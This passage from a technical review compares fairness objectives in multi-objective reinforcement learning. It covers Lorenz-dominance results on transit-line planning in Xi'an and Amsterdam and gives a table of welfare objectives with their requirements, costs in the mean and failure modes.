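Michailidis and colleagues tested Lorenz dominance on a larger planning problem, in which an agent draws a new public transport line on a map of Xi'an or Amsterdam, one grid cell at a time. The subgroups are areas grouped by house price into two to ten bands, and each subgroup's return is the share of its travel demand that the line serves. Their method trains a single network to aim for whatever set of subgroup returns the user requests, rather than learning one policy. The network learns from the best plans found so far, as judged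 by Lorenz dominance, while the main comparison method uses Pareto dominance.

Sen welfare, the measure used to score the plans, multiplies the total return by one minus the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is 0 when all returns are equal). The Lorenz method scored higher for every number of subgroups, over five runs. For four subgroups, Sen welfare is equivalent to a generalised Gini function with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so it favours the kind of plan that the Lorenz method searches for. Sen welfare also doesn't measure how much of the improvement went to the worst-off area.

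Other results depend less on the choice of measure. With ten subgroups, the Pareto method produced more than sixty policies, while the basic Lorenz method kept fewer than ten. With more than six subgroups, the Lorenz method also had a better average score over many different weighted sums, a measure that doesn't specifically reward equality. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the network having fewer plans to learn. A third method did much worse than both, but they trained it for only 30,000 steps, compared with more than 200,000 in its original tests on larger problems.

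### Requirements, costs and failures

How much protecting the worst-off subgroup lowers the mean depends on the problem as well as the rule. The reduction was 1.5% for Weng's traffic signals and 29% for the otters. In language-model training, the λ of Multi-Task GRPO also trades average accuracy for worst-task accuracy. The cost column below shows how much lower the dispatcher's mean is than under Drop, with the same parameters as the previous comparison.

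| Objective | What the designer needs | Cost in the mean | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Only the combined reward | 0 | Small gains elsewhere pay for abandoning D |
| Minimum | Labels and comparable returns | 0.0375 | Puts all effort into a subgroup it can barely help |
| Floor | Labels and a level that every subgroup can reach | 0.0125 | Gives D no extra weight above the floor |
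| Gap limit | Labels, comparable returns and a limit | 0.0125 | Lowers better-off subgroups without helping anyone |
| Generalised Gini | Labels, comparable returns and weights | 0.0125 or 0.0375 | The weight on the worst-off doesn't grow as its return falls |
| Average of the worst two | Labels (or averages for each person) and comparable returns | 0.0375 | Ignores gains above the cut |
| Nash welfare | Labels, positive returns and a meaningful zero | 0.0125 | Becomes unstable when a return is close to zero |
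| Largest shortfall | Labels, comparable returns and each subgroup's best return | 0.0125 | Can leave a subgroup worse off than at the start |
| Lowest relative improvement | Labels, a starting point and each subgroup's best return | 0.0375 | Expects less for a subgroup whose best return is low |

These trade-offs assume that the available policies stay the same. If Drop answered every call from A, B and C on time, it would score 0.73 under the flatter Gini weights, above Lean's 0.71. Those weights would then select Drop, and D would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 even though the designer had changed nothing. Nash welfare would still select Lean, because Drop's product would rise only to 0.10.
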